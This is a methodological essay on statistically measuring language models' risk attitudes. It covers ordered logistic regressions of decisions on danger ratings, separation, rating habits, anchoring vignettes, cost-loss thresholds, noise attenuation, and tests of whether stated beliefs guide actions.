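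Sun and colleagues abbreviate the area as AUC, which may confuse readers because in classification AUC usually means the area under the ROC curve. That area measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, and it usually lies between 0.5 (chance) and 1 (perfect). The area here measures bias rather than accuracy or quality, so a value of 3.5 is not better than one of 2.5.

The area also treats the categories as evenly spaced, an assumption the ordered regression doesn't make. According to Perktold's documentation, the category labels have no numerical meaning beyond their order, but the expected category averages them as numbers. In triage, moving a patient from level 2 to level 1 therefore counts as much as moving one from level 5 to level 4. A researcher who thinks these moves should count differently can replace 1 to 5 with other scores and check whether the ranking of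 the models changes.

### The two-way version

When there are only two actions, an ordinary logistic regression is enough:

P(cautious action | x) = σ(β₀ + β₁x)

The slope β₁ is positive here for a model that responds to danger, because the formula gives the probability of the cautious action and adds the slope term. The decision threshold is the rating at which the two actions are equally likely. The log-odds are zero at that rating, so the threshold equals −β₀/β₁. The noisiness of the choice is 1/|β₁|, the distance from the threshold at which the probability of the more likely action reaches 73%.

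The five-category model amounts to four of these regressions with a shared slope. Merging categories 1 and 2 of the worked example into "cautious" and the rest into "not cautious" gives a probability of caution of σ(−5 + 8x). The threshold is then 5/8, a rating of 62.5, and the noisiness is 1/8, or 12.5 points. To convert the cut-point of −5 into a threshold on the belief scale, one divides it by the slope and reverses the sign.

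Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied this kind of regression to whether a model answers a question or abstains. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and derived its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Then they asked the same questions with an added option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. The fitted threshold was a confidence of about 77%, and the noisiness, which they call policy temperature, was about 20 points. The switch from abstaining to answering is therefore very gradual. By the formula, GPT-4o would still answer about 27% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and still abstain about 27% of the time at 97%. The threshold also depends on the prompt as much as on the model, since the instructions included the advice that it is "better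 to be safe than sorry".

The two-way version suits decisions that naturally have two options, such as whether to give a patient the last free bed. It also suits models that use only two of the five categories, and small samples, because it estimates two numbers instead of five. Its threshold is in the same units as the belief, so if the belief is a probability, a researcher can compare it directly with the threshold implied by how bad each of the two mistakes is. But collapsing five real levels into two discards information. Researchers who do this should choose the dividing line in advance, because a different line gives a different threshold.

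A threshold can also fall outside the scale. With β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 3, the formula gives −0.67. The model takes the cautious action 88% of the time even at a rating of zero, so no rating on the scale makes the two actions equally likely. The threshold is then better described as "below the scale" than by the number. If the slope is close to zero, the threshold can take almost any value.

When the belief is a stated probability, the regression can use either the probability itself or its log-odds. Smolin and Wilder use the log-odds, so moving from 1% to 2% changes the decision about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, which is sensible if small probabilities of disaster matter. They also tried a more flexible curve, but it did not detectably improve prediction. It's less clear that a danger rating of "80 out of 100" should also be converted to log-odds. The simplest check is to plot the share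 of cautious decisions in each band of ratings against the fitted curve.

### When the decisions split perfectly

The software uses maximum likelihood to choose the slope and cut-points that make the observed decisions most probable, but no such values exist for a perfectly consistent language model.

Suppose a model rates four patients at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and refers only the last two. With the threshold fixed at 50, the probability of getting exactly these four decisions is 48% for a slope of 10, 77% for a slope of 20 and 98.7% for a slope of 50. A steeper curve always fits these decisions better, so the best slope is infinite, which is called separation.

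*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves a general criterion for when a finite estimate exists, which also covers ordered models. With one rating and one slope, the criterion can be checked by eye after sorting the trials by danger rating. The slope has no finite estimate if no category 5 decision has a higher rating than any category 4 decision, no category 4 decision has a higher rating than any category 3 decision, and so on down the scale. One pair of neighbouring categories with overlapping ratings is enough to make the estimate finite. Sharing a single border value does not count as overlap, which matters because models tend to give round numbers.

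Separation is most likely in the models with the most orderly decisions. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting on a sharp threshold. In Sun and colleagues' fixed-condition runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the most common category for its band of ratings in at least 99% of trials in every task. The main curves came from the randomised trials, but separation is a real possibility there too.

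Software rarely reports an infinite slope as infinite. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, describe the usual signs: very large coefficients, enormous or missing standard errors, and p-values close to 1. In a survey of trips to a Texas lake, everyone who had paid the annual user fee had also made a trip. A logistic regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, and R printed no warning. Someone who looked only at the p-value would conclude that the fee didn't matter, even though paying it perfectly predicted making a trip.

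These signs can also be absent. Rusch and colleagues refitted the same data with a slightly different type of regression and got a coefficient of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, which looks normal. Only the convergence warnings during fitting indicated the problem. Perktold's source code for the ordered model in statsmodels doesn't check for separation, so a very steep slope may only reflect where the search stopped. Comparing two such slopes would be meaningless. Sun and colleagues have published their trial-level data, so readers can check their slopes for this problem.

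In models with several predictors, a few cases can be enough to prevent usable estimates. Sablica and colleagues modelled 300 people's willingness to share health data, rated on a four-point scale, using their knowledge, their trust in the insurer and the interaction of the two. The only four respondents with high knowledge and low trust all gave the lowest answer. As a result, the fit produced huge coefficients and no standard errors, and changing the search method could not have fixed it. The same could happen to a researcher who adds several features of the scenario to the regression alongside the danger rating.

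Collecting more data often helps, especially cases near the point where the model changes its decision, but it doesn't guarantee finite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a regression on about 5.5 million observations. If a model applies a fixed cut-off to its own rating, no number of trials will produce an overlap.

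A common remedy is to add a small penalty against extreme values. The statistician David Firth proposed the best-known version, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) examines how it keeps the estimates finite and pulls them towards zero. A Bayesian fit has a similar effect because it uses a prior distribution, which specifies in advance which slopes are plausible. In the four-patient example, with the threshold still at 50, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 gives a most probable slope of about 9. If the standard deviation is 20, the slope is about 16. The data show only that the slope is steep, so the estimate of its size depends on the prior. Rusch and colleagues mention the view that such methods don't really solve the problem of inference, which seems right for the size of a separated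 slope. The researcher should at least show the result under two or three priors.

Removing the predictor that causes separation would do harm here, because that predictor is the danger rating, whose influence is in question. Rusch and colleagues advise against removing such predictors, but Stata drops them by default, along with the observations involved, when the separation is not complete. Deleting the trials that produce the separation would be no better, since they are the model's most consistent behaviour.

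Separation affects the area much less than the slope. Suppose the four decisions were category 4 for the patients rated 20 and 40 and category 2 for those rated 60 and 80. The curve then steps down from 4 to 2 somewhere between 40 and 60, and the area is 2.8 if the step is at 40 and 3.2 if at 60. One can therefore report the bias as "between 2.8 and 3.2" and the sensitivity as "too steep to measure with these cases".

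### Categories that a model never uses

A cautious language model may never choose category 5. Sablica and colleagues show that an ordered model has no finite estimate if one of its categories is empty, because the software can always improve the fit by narrowing the empty category. Sun and colleagues deal with this by keeping only the categories that occur in each agent's data for a task. A language model that only uses categories 2, 3 and 4 then gets two cut-points instead of four, and its curve stays between 2 and 4 at every rating.

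That is a reasonable solution, but the short formula for the expected category no longer works. For categories c₁ < c₂ < … < c_m, one has to weight each cumulative probability by the gap to the next category:

E[Y] = c_m − Σ (c_{j+1} − c_j) · P(Y ≤ c_j)

with the sum running from j = 1 to m − 1. The exact formula for the area needs the same weights. It is easy to go wrong here, because statsmodels relabels whatever categories it finds as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose a reckless model only uses categories 3, 4 and 5. An analyst who treats the three columns of output as categories 1, 2 and 3 will subtract 2 from its area and take it for a cautious model.

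A category can be empty even if the model would sometimes choose it. A model with a 3% chance of choosing category 5 on each trial has about a 5% chance of never choosing it in 100 trials. The model may also not have seen a case mild enough. Merging a rare category with its neighbour for every agent avoids the problem but loses some detail. If a model always makes the same decision, there is no curve to fit. Its area is the number of that category, and its sensitivity is unknown if its ratings barely varied. But if they did vary, its decisions didn't respond to them. Kumaran and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, and left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

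### One slope for four borders

The ordered model assumes that the danger rating has the same effect on the log-odds at every border between categories, so the four log-odds are parallel straight lines when plotted against the rating. This assumption is often doubtful, especially in triage, where the less urgent levels mostly measure workload. The danger rating should therefore matter a lot at the border between levels 2 and 3 and much less at the border between levels 4 and 5. A single slope would be a compromise that fits neither border well.

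One can check this assumption by fitting the two-way regression at each of the four borders (category 1 against the rest, 1–2 against 3–5, and so on) and comparing the slopes. Some variation is normal, especially at borders with few decisions on one side. Derr (SAS Institute, 2013) discusses how to judge which predictors satisfy the assumption and describes partial proportional odds models, which let some predictors have a different slope at each border.

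Separate slopes create a new problem because lines that aren't parallel eventually cross. Suppose the log-odds are −14 + 16x for category 1 and −3 + 4x for category 2 or below, where x is the rating divided by 100. At a rating of 100, the first gives a probability of 88% and the second 73%, so category 2 alone would have a probability of −15%. The lines cross at a rating of about 92, and above that the probability of category 2 is always negative. Johnson adds that if the lines are truly not parallel, one may have to question whether the outcome is a single ordered scale at all, which seems a fair question for triage levels.

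If the slopes clearly differ, reporting the four thresholds and slopes is more honest than reporting a single sensitivity. The area is less affected, and one can still compute it by subtracting the areas under the four separate curves from 5. If the result is close to the area from the ordinary model, the failed assumption had little effect on the bias.

### Ratings that a model never gave

The area covers the whole scale from 0 to 100, including any part that a model never used, where the curve is guesswork.

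Suppose two models rate every patient between 60 and 85. Model A is the worked example, and Model B has a slope of −4 and cut-points of −4.1, −2.1, −0.1 and 1.9. Their expected decisions are quite similar over that range. At a rating of 60, the expected decision is 2.61 for A and 2.38 for B, and at 85 it is 1.72 for A and 1.92 for B. Both average 2.15 between those ratings. Over the full scale, however, the area is 3.00 for A and 2.58 for B. B therefore looks clearly more cautious on the published measure, but the whole difference comes from ratings that neither model gave.

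The remedy is to compute the average height over a range [a, b] that all the agents actually used:

Area over [a, b] = 5 − Σ [ln(1 + e^(θ_k − βb)) − ln(1 + e^(θ_k − βa))] / [−β(b − a)]

To keep one odd trial from stretching the range, a researcher might take the middle 90% of each agent's ratings and use only the range where they overlap. If one model rates everything above 70 and another everything below 50, there is no overlap, so the models' areas can't be compared and the researcher needs other cases. Using the overlap ensures that the comparison is based on decisions both models made, though the same rating may still mean different things for the two models.

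### Pooling agents

Sun and colleagues fit the curve to each agent separately. They considered sharing information between agents but decided against it because it would confuse real differences between models with a statistical pull towards the average.

The alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats the agents' slopes and cut-points as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with them. Each agent's estimate then moves towards the group average, and it moves further if the agent's own data are weak. In the simplest case, the weight on an agent's own estimate is

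w = (variance between agents) / (variance between agents + squared standard error of the agent's estimate)

Suppose slopes average −8 across agents with a standard deviation of 3, and one model's own estimate is −20. If that estimate has a standard error of 6, its weight is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is −10.4. If the standard error is 1, the weight is 0.9 and the pooled estimate is −18.8. Pooling pulls less precise estimates further toward the average, so a model is less likely to look extreme by chance.

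The objection to pooling has some force with only six models, because the spread between them is hard to estimate. Pooling also pulls the models' estimates together, which is a problem if the question is whether the models resemble each other. But the unpooled fit handles separation and rarely used categories poorly, and those are the cases where pooling would change the estimates most. A sensible compromise is to publish both sets of estimates and to give models and people separate group averages, so that neither group's estimates are pulled toward the other's. If a model's rank differs between the two sets, its data were probably too weak to rank it.

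### Intervals and repeated runs

An estimated slope of −8 supports very different conclusions if its interval runs from −9 to −7 than if it runs from −20 to −3. The statistical methods that Sun and colleagues describe don't include intervals for the slope or the area, but the bootstrap can provide both. It draws scenarios at random from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then refits the curve and recomputes the slope and the area. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each measure form its interval. If two models faced the same scenarios, each repetition should use the same draw for both, and the interval should be computed for the difference between the models in slope or area.

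It's important to draw whole scenarios, with all their runs. Kumaran and colleagues did this for an experiment that posed each question under several conditions. For another part of the study, which used ordinary regression on repeated questions, they warn that the standard errors may be slightly too small.

Bootstrapping doesn't fix a separated fit. If the full set of decisions splits perfectly, so does every sample drawn from it, and the interval will contain only artefacts. Even when the full set overlaps, some samples may split perfectly, and a penalised fit keeps those from producing extremely large slopes. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the category borders unless the researcher redraws them in every bootstrap round.

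Repeated runs of the same scenario add much less information than their number suggests. If n runs come in groups of m per scenario, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent trials:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For example, Sun and colleagues' 90 fixed-condition runs per task come in groups of 30. If runs within a group have a correlation of 0.95, the 90 runs carry about as much information as 3.2 independent trials, and a regression that treated them all as independent would give standard errors about five times too small. Even with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 5.8 independent trials.

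Repeats are more informative for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeats were nearly identical. Grok 4's danger ratings within a condition had a typical spread of 16% of their mean, averaged over the three tasks, so its repeats give some indication of how erratic its judgement is.

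## What a shifted or steeper curve can mean

If one agent's curve lies higher or falls more steeply than another's, the two may differ in their attitude to risk. But they may also differ in how they use the rating scale, how bad they consider a mistake, how noisy their ratings are, or how they interpret the decision options.

### Rating habits

A rating depends on how the respondent uses the scale as well as on what they believe. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises a standard account of how people answer survey questions, in which they work out what the question means, recall what is relevant, form a judgement, and then translate it into a point on the scale. Two people who make the same judgement can still give different numbers if they translate it differently. The rating prompts that Sun and colleagues print leave plenty of room for such differences,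 because they label only the ends of the scale (0 for safe or calm, 100 for dangerous or turbulent) and don't define values in between, such as 40.

The worked example of the regression had a slope of −8, cut-points of −7, −5, −3 and −1, and an area of 3.00. Suppose a second agent acts exactly like that one in every situation but rates each situation 15 points higher. Where the first agent gives a rating of 50, the second gives 65, and both have an expected decision of 3.00. When the first agent gives a rating of 65, however, its expected decision is 2.42. Compared at equal ratings, the second agent therefore looks more aggressive, and its area is about 3.49. (Ratings stop at 100, so the habit can't add a full 15 points in the most dangerous situations.)

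More generally, if the first agent's rating is x and the other agent reports a + bx, the regression gives the other agent

slope = β/b, cut-points = θ_k + βa/b

An agent that adds 15 points to its ratings has a = 0.15 and b = 1, which lowers every cut-point by 1.2. An agent that squeezes its ratings into the middle half of the scale has a = 0.25 and b = 0.5. Its slope is −16, so it looks twice as sensitive as it is.

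| Rating habit | Rating where the first agent gives 50 | Slope | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50 | −8 | 3.00 |
| Adds 15 points | 65 | −8 | 3.49 |
| Squeezes into 25–75 | 50 | −16 | 3.00 |
| Squeezes into 50–100 | 75 | −16 | 3.98 |

The curve fits equally well in all four cases, so a good fit is no evidence against a rating habit. Comparing the agents only over the ratings they all used doesn't help either, because the same rating stands for different levels of danger for different agents.

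Language models favour certain numbers, at least when they rate their own confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. The most common rating was 95 for GPT-5.2, 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 for the two Llama 4 models. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings still clustered near the top. If danger ratings cluster in the same way, the differences between models' curves will partly reflect which numbers each model favours.

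The design of the scale also affects ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as replacing 0–10 with −5 to +5, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds, a far larger share than for sentiment or political leaning. Toxicity, like danger, runs from none to a lot, so danger ratings may be similarly sensitive. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference. If every agent uses the same scale, a distortion they all share won't change their ranking, but it will change whether an area of 2.8 looks cautious in absolute terms.

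Differences between raters can be larger than differences between the cases they rate. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models score 189 interviews for symptoms of depression, using various prompts. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in the scores, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between the people interviewed. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people by depression about equally well, but Qwen would have flagged 24% of them and Mistral 80%. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. These were small models that answered without reasoning, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest models.

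### Reference cases that every agent rates

Survey researchers correct for rating habits with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical cases that every respondent rates on the same scale as the main question. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico's voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five fictional people without clean drinking water had. One of them, Moses, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After King and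 colleagues adjusted for the ratings of the fictional people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

In its simplest form, the correction needs two reference cases. Let y be an agent's rating of a new case, and let z₁ and z₂ be its ratings of a mild and a severe reference case:

corrected rating = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Suppose the first agent in the table rates the two reference cases at 30 and 70, and a new patient at 50. The corrected rating is (50 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.5. The agent that adds 15 points gives 45, 85 and 65, and the agent that squeezes its ratings into the middle half of the scale gives 40, 60 and 50. Both corrected ratings are also 0.5. After the correction, all three agents have the same curve.

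The formula assumes that a habit only shifts or stretches the scale. King and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the order of the ratings, recording whether a new case falls below the first reference case, level with it, between the first and second, and so on. This version allows any habit that preserves order, but it loses detail.

Both versions assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that an agent uses the scale the same way for the reference cases and the main question. This could fail if the reference cases are short paragraphs and the agent gives the main rating after a 60-step drone flight. Vignette equivalence means that all agents see the same level of danger in a given reference case, apart from random error.

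Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose one model rates a reference patient at 30 and another at 45. The second model may use higher numbers for the same estimated danger, or it may estimate the danger to be higher. The correction treats the whole difference as a habit of using higher numbers. If the second model instead estimates more danger in every case and still acts like the first, it is more willing to take risks, and the correction would erase the difference the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers therefore can't use reference cases to distinguish a habit of using high numbers from a general tendency to estimate more danger. They can use them to show that a model's ratings are unusual for one kind of case, such as breathing problems, which a uniform habit wouldn't explain.

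The assumptions often fail in people too. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) tested both on older English people's ratings of cognitive and physical functioning. It rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* found that pictures seemed to satisfy response consistency better than text did, but it was still hard to get different groups to interpret the cases alike.

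With language models, the researcher also has to decide where to put the reference cases. If they come before the main question in the same conversation, they may change the rating they are supposed to correct. *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data* (Paccagnella and Guidolin, 2023) treats this order as a source of differences between human respondents, and King and colleagues recommend asking the main question first. Separate conversations avoid the problem but make response consistency less certain. It may also be worth asking a model directly which of several reference cases a new case most resembles. King and colleagues tried something similar with people and found that it worked less well, partly because respondents struggled to remember all the vignettes at once, whereas a model can have them all in its prompt.

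Even a successful correction leaves some disagreement. Lin used questionnaire results for 40 people to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. This cut disagreement between raters from 40% of the remaining people to 20%. The rest persisted because the raters ranked people differently, which no shift or stretch of the scale can fix.

A researcher can also replace the danger rating with the probability of a defined event, such as admission to intensive care within 24 hours, and compare the answers with what happened. If a model gives each patient in a group a 5% probability and 10% of them end up in intensive care, its numbers are too low. The comparison doesn't show whether the model underestimates the danger or just writes low numbers. A probability also leaves out how bad the event would be.

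### How bad a mistake is

Weather forecasters use a simple model of precautions that goes back to the early twentieth century. *Predictability and economic value* gives the example of ice on a road. Someone can prevent the damage at a cost C, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if ice forms. The precaution costs C whether or not ice forms. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore take the precaution when

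p × L > C, or p > C/L

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 10 the threshold is 0.10, as in an example that Palmer and Richardson give in *Decisions, decisions…!*

A cautious curve doesn't establish risk aversion. Suppose an agent takes the precaution at any probability above 0.05. It may count the loss as 20 instead of 10, since 1/20 is 0.05. It is then risk-neutral and only has a different view of the stakes. Or it may agree that the loss is 10, but its disutility, which measures how bad an outcome is for the agent, may be the loss to the power of 1.3. Since 10^1.3 is about 20 and 1^1.3 is 1, the threshold is again 0.05. The agent is risk-averse in the economist's sense only in the second case, because its disutility then grows faster than the loss.

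Regret or misreported beliefs can produce the same threshold. In regret theory, which *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* applies to medicine, an agent also suffers from comparing what it chose with what it gave up. An agent that adds 10 units of regret to a loss it could have prevented, and none to a wasted precaution, will act at 0.05. An agent that acts when it believes the probability is 0.10, but habitually reports half the probability it acts on, will also appear to act at 0.05.

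Doctors use a version of the rule based on the benefit B of treating a sick patient and the harm H of treating a healthy one. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H). In the ice example, the precaution saves 9 if ice forms and wastes 1 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), again 0.10. The formula depends only on the ratio of B to H, so a threshold reveals that ratio but not whether an unusual ratio comes from the agent's view of the facts, its values or the curvature of its utility function.

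Thresholds at several levels of the stakes reveal more. If the cost stays at 1 and the loss changes, the two explanations predict different thresholds:

| Loss | Indifferent to risk | Counts the loss double | Disutility is loss to the power of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

An agent that doubles every loss halves every threshold, whereas an agent with a curved utility function departs further from the neutral rule as the loss grows. Even this comparison depends on how the agent sees the stakes. If it suspects that large losses bring further harm, such as bankruptcy, it may count a loss of 10 as 20 and a loss of 100 as 400, and its thresholds would then be almost the same as those the curved function predicts.

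This distinction probably doesn't make sense in triage. Money comes in units, so one can ask whether losing £100 is more than ten times as bad as losing £10, but a missed emergency has no such unit. A researcher can estimate how many unnecessary referrals a model treats as equivalent to one missed emergency, but can't separate that number into the size of the loss and the curvature of the model's utility function.

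Sun and colleagues leave the model to fill in most of the stakes in their tasks. The drone prompt includes the fact that walls "drain battery faster on collision" but not how much faster. A model that treats a collision as a slightly emptier battery would sensibly fly differently from one that treats it as a wrecked drone, even if both gave the same danger rating. In the triage task, they don't give the size of the penalties for under-triage and over-triage, so readers can't work out which threshold the penalties would justify.

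Stating the costs in the prompt helps test whether models differ because they assumed different stakes. If the differences disappear, they probably did. If the differences remain, a model may have ignored the stated costs, misapplied them, or weighed other concerns, such as avoiding blame. The way the choice is presented also matters. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same choice as a probability threshold, as costs of the two errors, and as a bet, which are equivalent only for a risk-neutral agent. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept the bet, which could be risk aversion or just a reaction to the word "bet".

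### Noise in the ratings

A rating that varies at random makes a model look less sensitive than it is. Suppose the beliefs that guide an agent's decisions have a standard deviation of 0.15 across situations, and the recorded ratings differ from those beliefs by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest ratings are then partly high by luck, and the beliefs behind them are closer to the average. In an ordinary linear regression, the slope shrinks by the attenuation ratio:

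λ = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.01) = 0.69

A slope of −8 would shrink to about −5.5.

In a logistic model the slope shrinks further. Situations with the same recorded rating still differ in the belief behind them, so the fitted curve is an average of steep curves at slightly different positions, and such an average is shallower than any of them. If beliefs and noise both follow a bell curve, a common approximation is

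fitted slope ≈ λβ / √(1 + 0.35 β² λ σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A true slope of −8 then appears as about −5.2, and a true slope of −40 as about −12.5. With this much noise, even an agent that applied a perfectly sharp threshold to its beliefs would have a fitted slope of only about −14. A fivefold difference in sensitivity between two agents can therefore look like a difference of less than two and a half times, and dividing each slope by 0.69 would restore only part of it.

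Noise can also change the area, because the flatter curve pivots around the agent's average rating. In the example, the area stays at 3.00 if the average is 50 but falls to about 2.78 if it is 70, so the noise makes the agent look more cautious.

To estimate the noise, a researcher can have a model rate each case several times in fresh contexts. The variance within cases estimates the noise variance, and subtracting it from the total variance of single ratings leaves the true variance. In the example, 0.0325 − 0.01 = 0.0225. Averaging four ratings per case cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the ratio from 0.69 to 0.90, and averaging ten raises it to 0.96. If more ratings are too expensive, one can replace each rating with

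average rating + λ · (rating − average rating)

and fit the curve to the adjusted values. This works well for gentle slopes and poorly for steep ones, since it leaves out the extra flattening.

How much of the variation in a model's ratings counts as noise depends on whether the rating and the decision come from the same reply. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. If a model gives its rating and its decision in the same reply, the same reasoning lies behind both, so that half is a real change of belief and doesn't flatten the curve. In the example, the ratio would then be 0.0275/0.0325, or 0.85. If the rating comes from a separate conversation, all of the variation counts as noise. Correcting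 a single-reply study with the spread from separate conversations would therefore make the model look too sensitive.

Qwen3-Max's drone ratings in Sun and colleagues' study raise a similar problem. The ratings' standard deviation under fixed conditions was 51.6% of their mean, by far the highest figure for any model in any task. At an average rating of 40, that would be about 21 points. But the model gave each rating after a new flight, so some of the spread may reflect differences in how the flights went. Having it rate the same flight log several times would show how much of the spread was noise.

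Repeated ratings can't reveal a constant error, such as a model always adding 15 points, because the error adds no noise. Repeating one prompt also misses variation that comes from the wording. In Lin's study, raters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with how well their scores agreed across different instructions, but only 0.02 with their consistency across the eight symptoms. Varying the wording of the repeats is therefore better than sending the same prompt ten times.

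### What the decision options mean to the model

Sun and colleagues suggest that risk sensitivity varies between tasks partly because of what the decision categories mean. Differences in how models interpret those categories could also explain differences between models. In triage, one model may reserve level 1 for patients who need resuscitation, while another assigns it to anyone in serious danger. If the agent in the worked example interpreted level 1 more strictly and chose level 2 wherever it now chooses level 1, its area would rise from 3.00 to 3.16 and it would look less cautious.

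A model may also give a stock answer in some trials, which changes its curve. Suppose an agent ignores its danger rating in 30% of investment trials and picks a conventional portfolio in category 2, but behaves like the worked example in the rest. The average height of its curve falls from 3.00 to 0.7 × 3.00 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.70, and the gap between its expected decisions at ratings of 0 and 100 shrinks from 3.36 to 2.35. The agent looks more cautious and less sensitive to danger, although its response to danger is unchanged in the other 70% of trials.

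There is good evidence that labels affect models' answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and gave little weight to "rather important", regardless of meaning. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' survey answers depended strongly on the order and labelling of the options. In Lin's study, the letters A to D stood for how often a person had a symptom. When the order was reversed, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85.

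To check for this, a researcher can reverse the numbering of the options, or replace the labels with plain descriptions of what will happen to the patient. The researcher can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to assign described patients to the five levels, which will show how it interprets the levels. To test for stock answers, the researcher can use cases where caution and convention favor different choices, such as a client who has asked for no volatile assets. If the curve changes with the labels, the check doesn't show which version reflects the model's attitude to risk. An operator who wants to predict what the model will do should use the wording the model will see in deployment.

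## Testing whether the stated belief guides the decision

All of these interpretations assume that a model's stated rating guides its decision, which may not be true. A model could rate a patient's danger at 80 because the notes sound alarming, then pick the urgency level without using that rating. The regression would still produce a slope and an area, since both answers respond to the same notes, but these figures would not describe how the model turns a belief into an action.

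Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, checked whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite the paper as arguing that models' bets are inconsistent with those beliefs. This check detects a model that calls an event likely and then bets against it, but not one whose decisions draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

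### Two conditions that need no utility function

Yamin and colleagues derive two conditions that the stated beliefs of a roughly rational agent must meet. For each case, testing them requires a stated probability from one conversation, an action from another, and the true outcome, which the model never sees.

The sufficiency condition is that, given the stated belief, the action carries no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease and diagnoses 50 of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about the disease, the disease should be equally common among the patients it diagnosed and those it didn't. If 20 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the model's decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. The probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 30 patients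 in each group have the disease, the model badly underestimates the risk but still meets the condition.

The ordering condition is that choices shift towards actions suited to illness as the stated probability of illness rises. With two actions, this just means that the model never diagnoses less often at a higher probability. A third action, such as deferring to someone else, complicates matters because it may become more common and then less common again. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action *a* a value d_a, which is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, the condition is

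Σ q_a(p) · d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) · d_a

where q_a(p) is how often the model takes action *a* at probability p.

The test does not require knowing the values d_a. It sorts the cases into five bands by stated probability and checks whether any values between 0 and 1 make the sum rise from each band to the next. As a simplified example with three bands, suppose a model chooses "healthy", "defer" and "ill" 80%, 20% and 0% of the time in the lowest band, 30%, 60% and 10% in the middle one, and 5%, 25% and 70% in the highest. With values of 0, 2/3 and 1 for the three actions, the sums are 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87. Both steps are 0.37, and no other values make the smaller step larger, so the margin is 0.37. A negative margin would mean that no values make the sum rise from each band to the next.

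Neither condition requires the researcher to know what the model wants. Yamin and colleagues consider any agent that chooses its action probabilities q to maximise

Σ q_a · EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a* and C is a convex function that makes the choice somewhat random or pulls it towards a default. (With one standard choice of C, this becomes the two-way logistic regression.) The expected utilities depend on the patient only through the agent's belief. Once the belief is fixed, so are the action probabilities, whatever the utilities are, and any remaining variation in the action is unrelated to the disease. Yamin and colleagues show that the sufficiency condition also holds for an agent with the kind of risk aversion described by prospect theory, a well-known psychological account of choice. A researcher can therefore test the belief measure before knowing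 anything about the model's attitude to risk.

The test still assumes that utility depends only on the action and the outcome. Without this restriction, a suitable utility function could justify any behaviour. But the restriction can also fail a model that reported its belief correctly. Suppose a model refers older patients more readily at the same stated probability because it gives their safety more weight. If the disease is more common in older people, the model fails the sufficiency condition. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the belief, on the grounds that no observation could tell the two apart.

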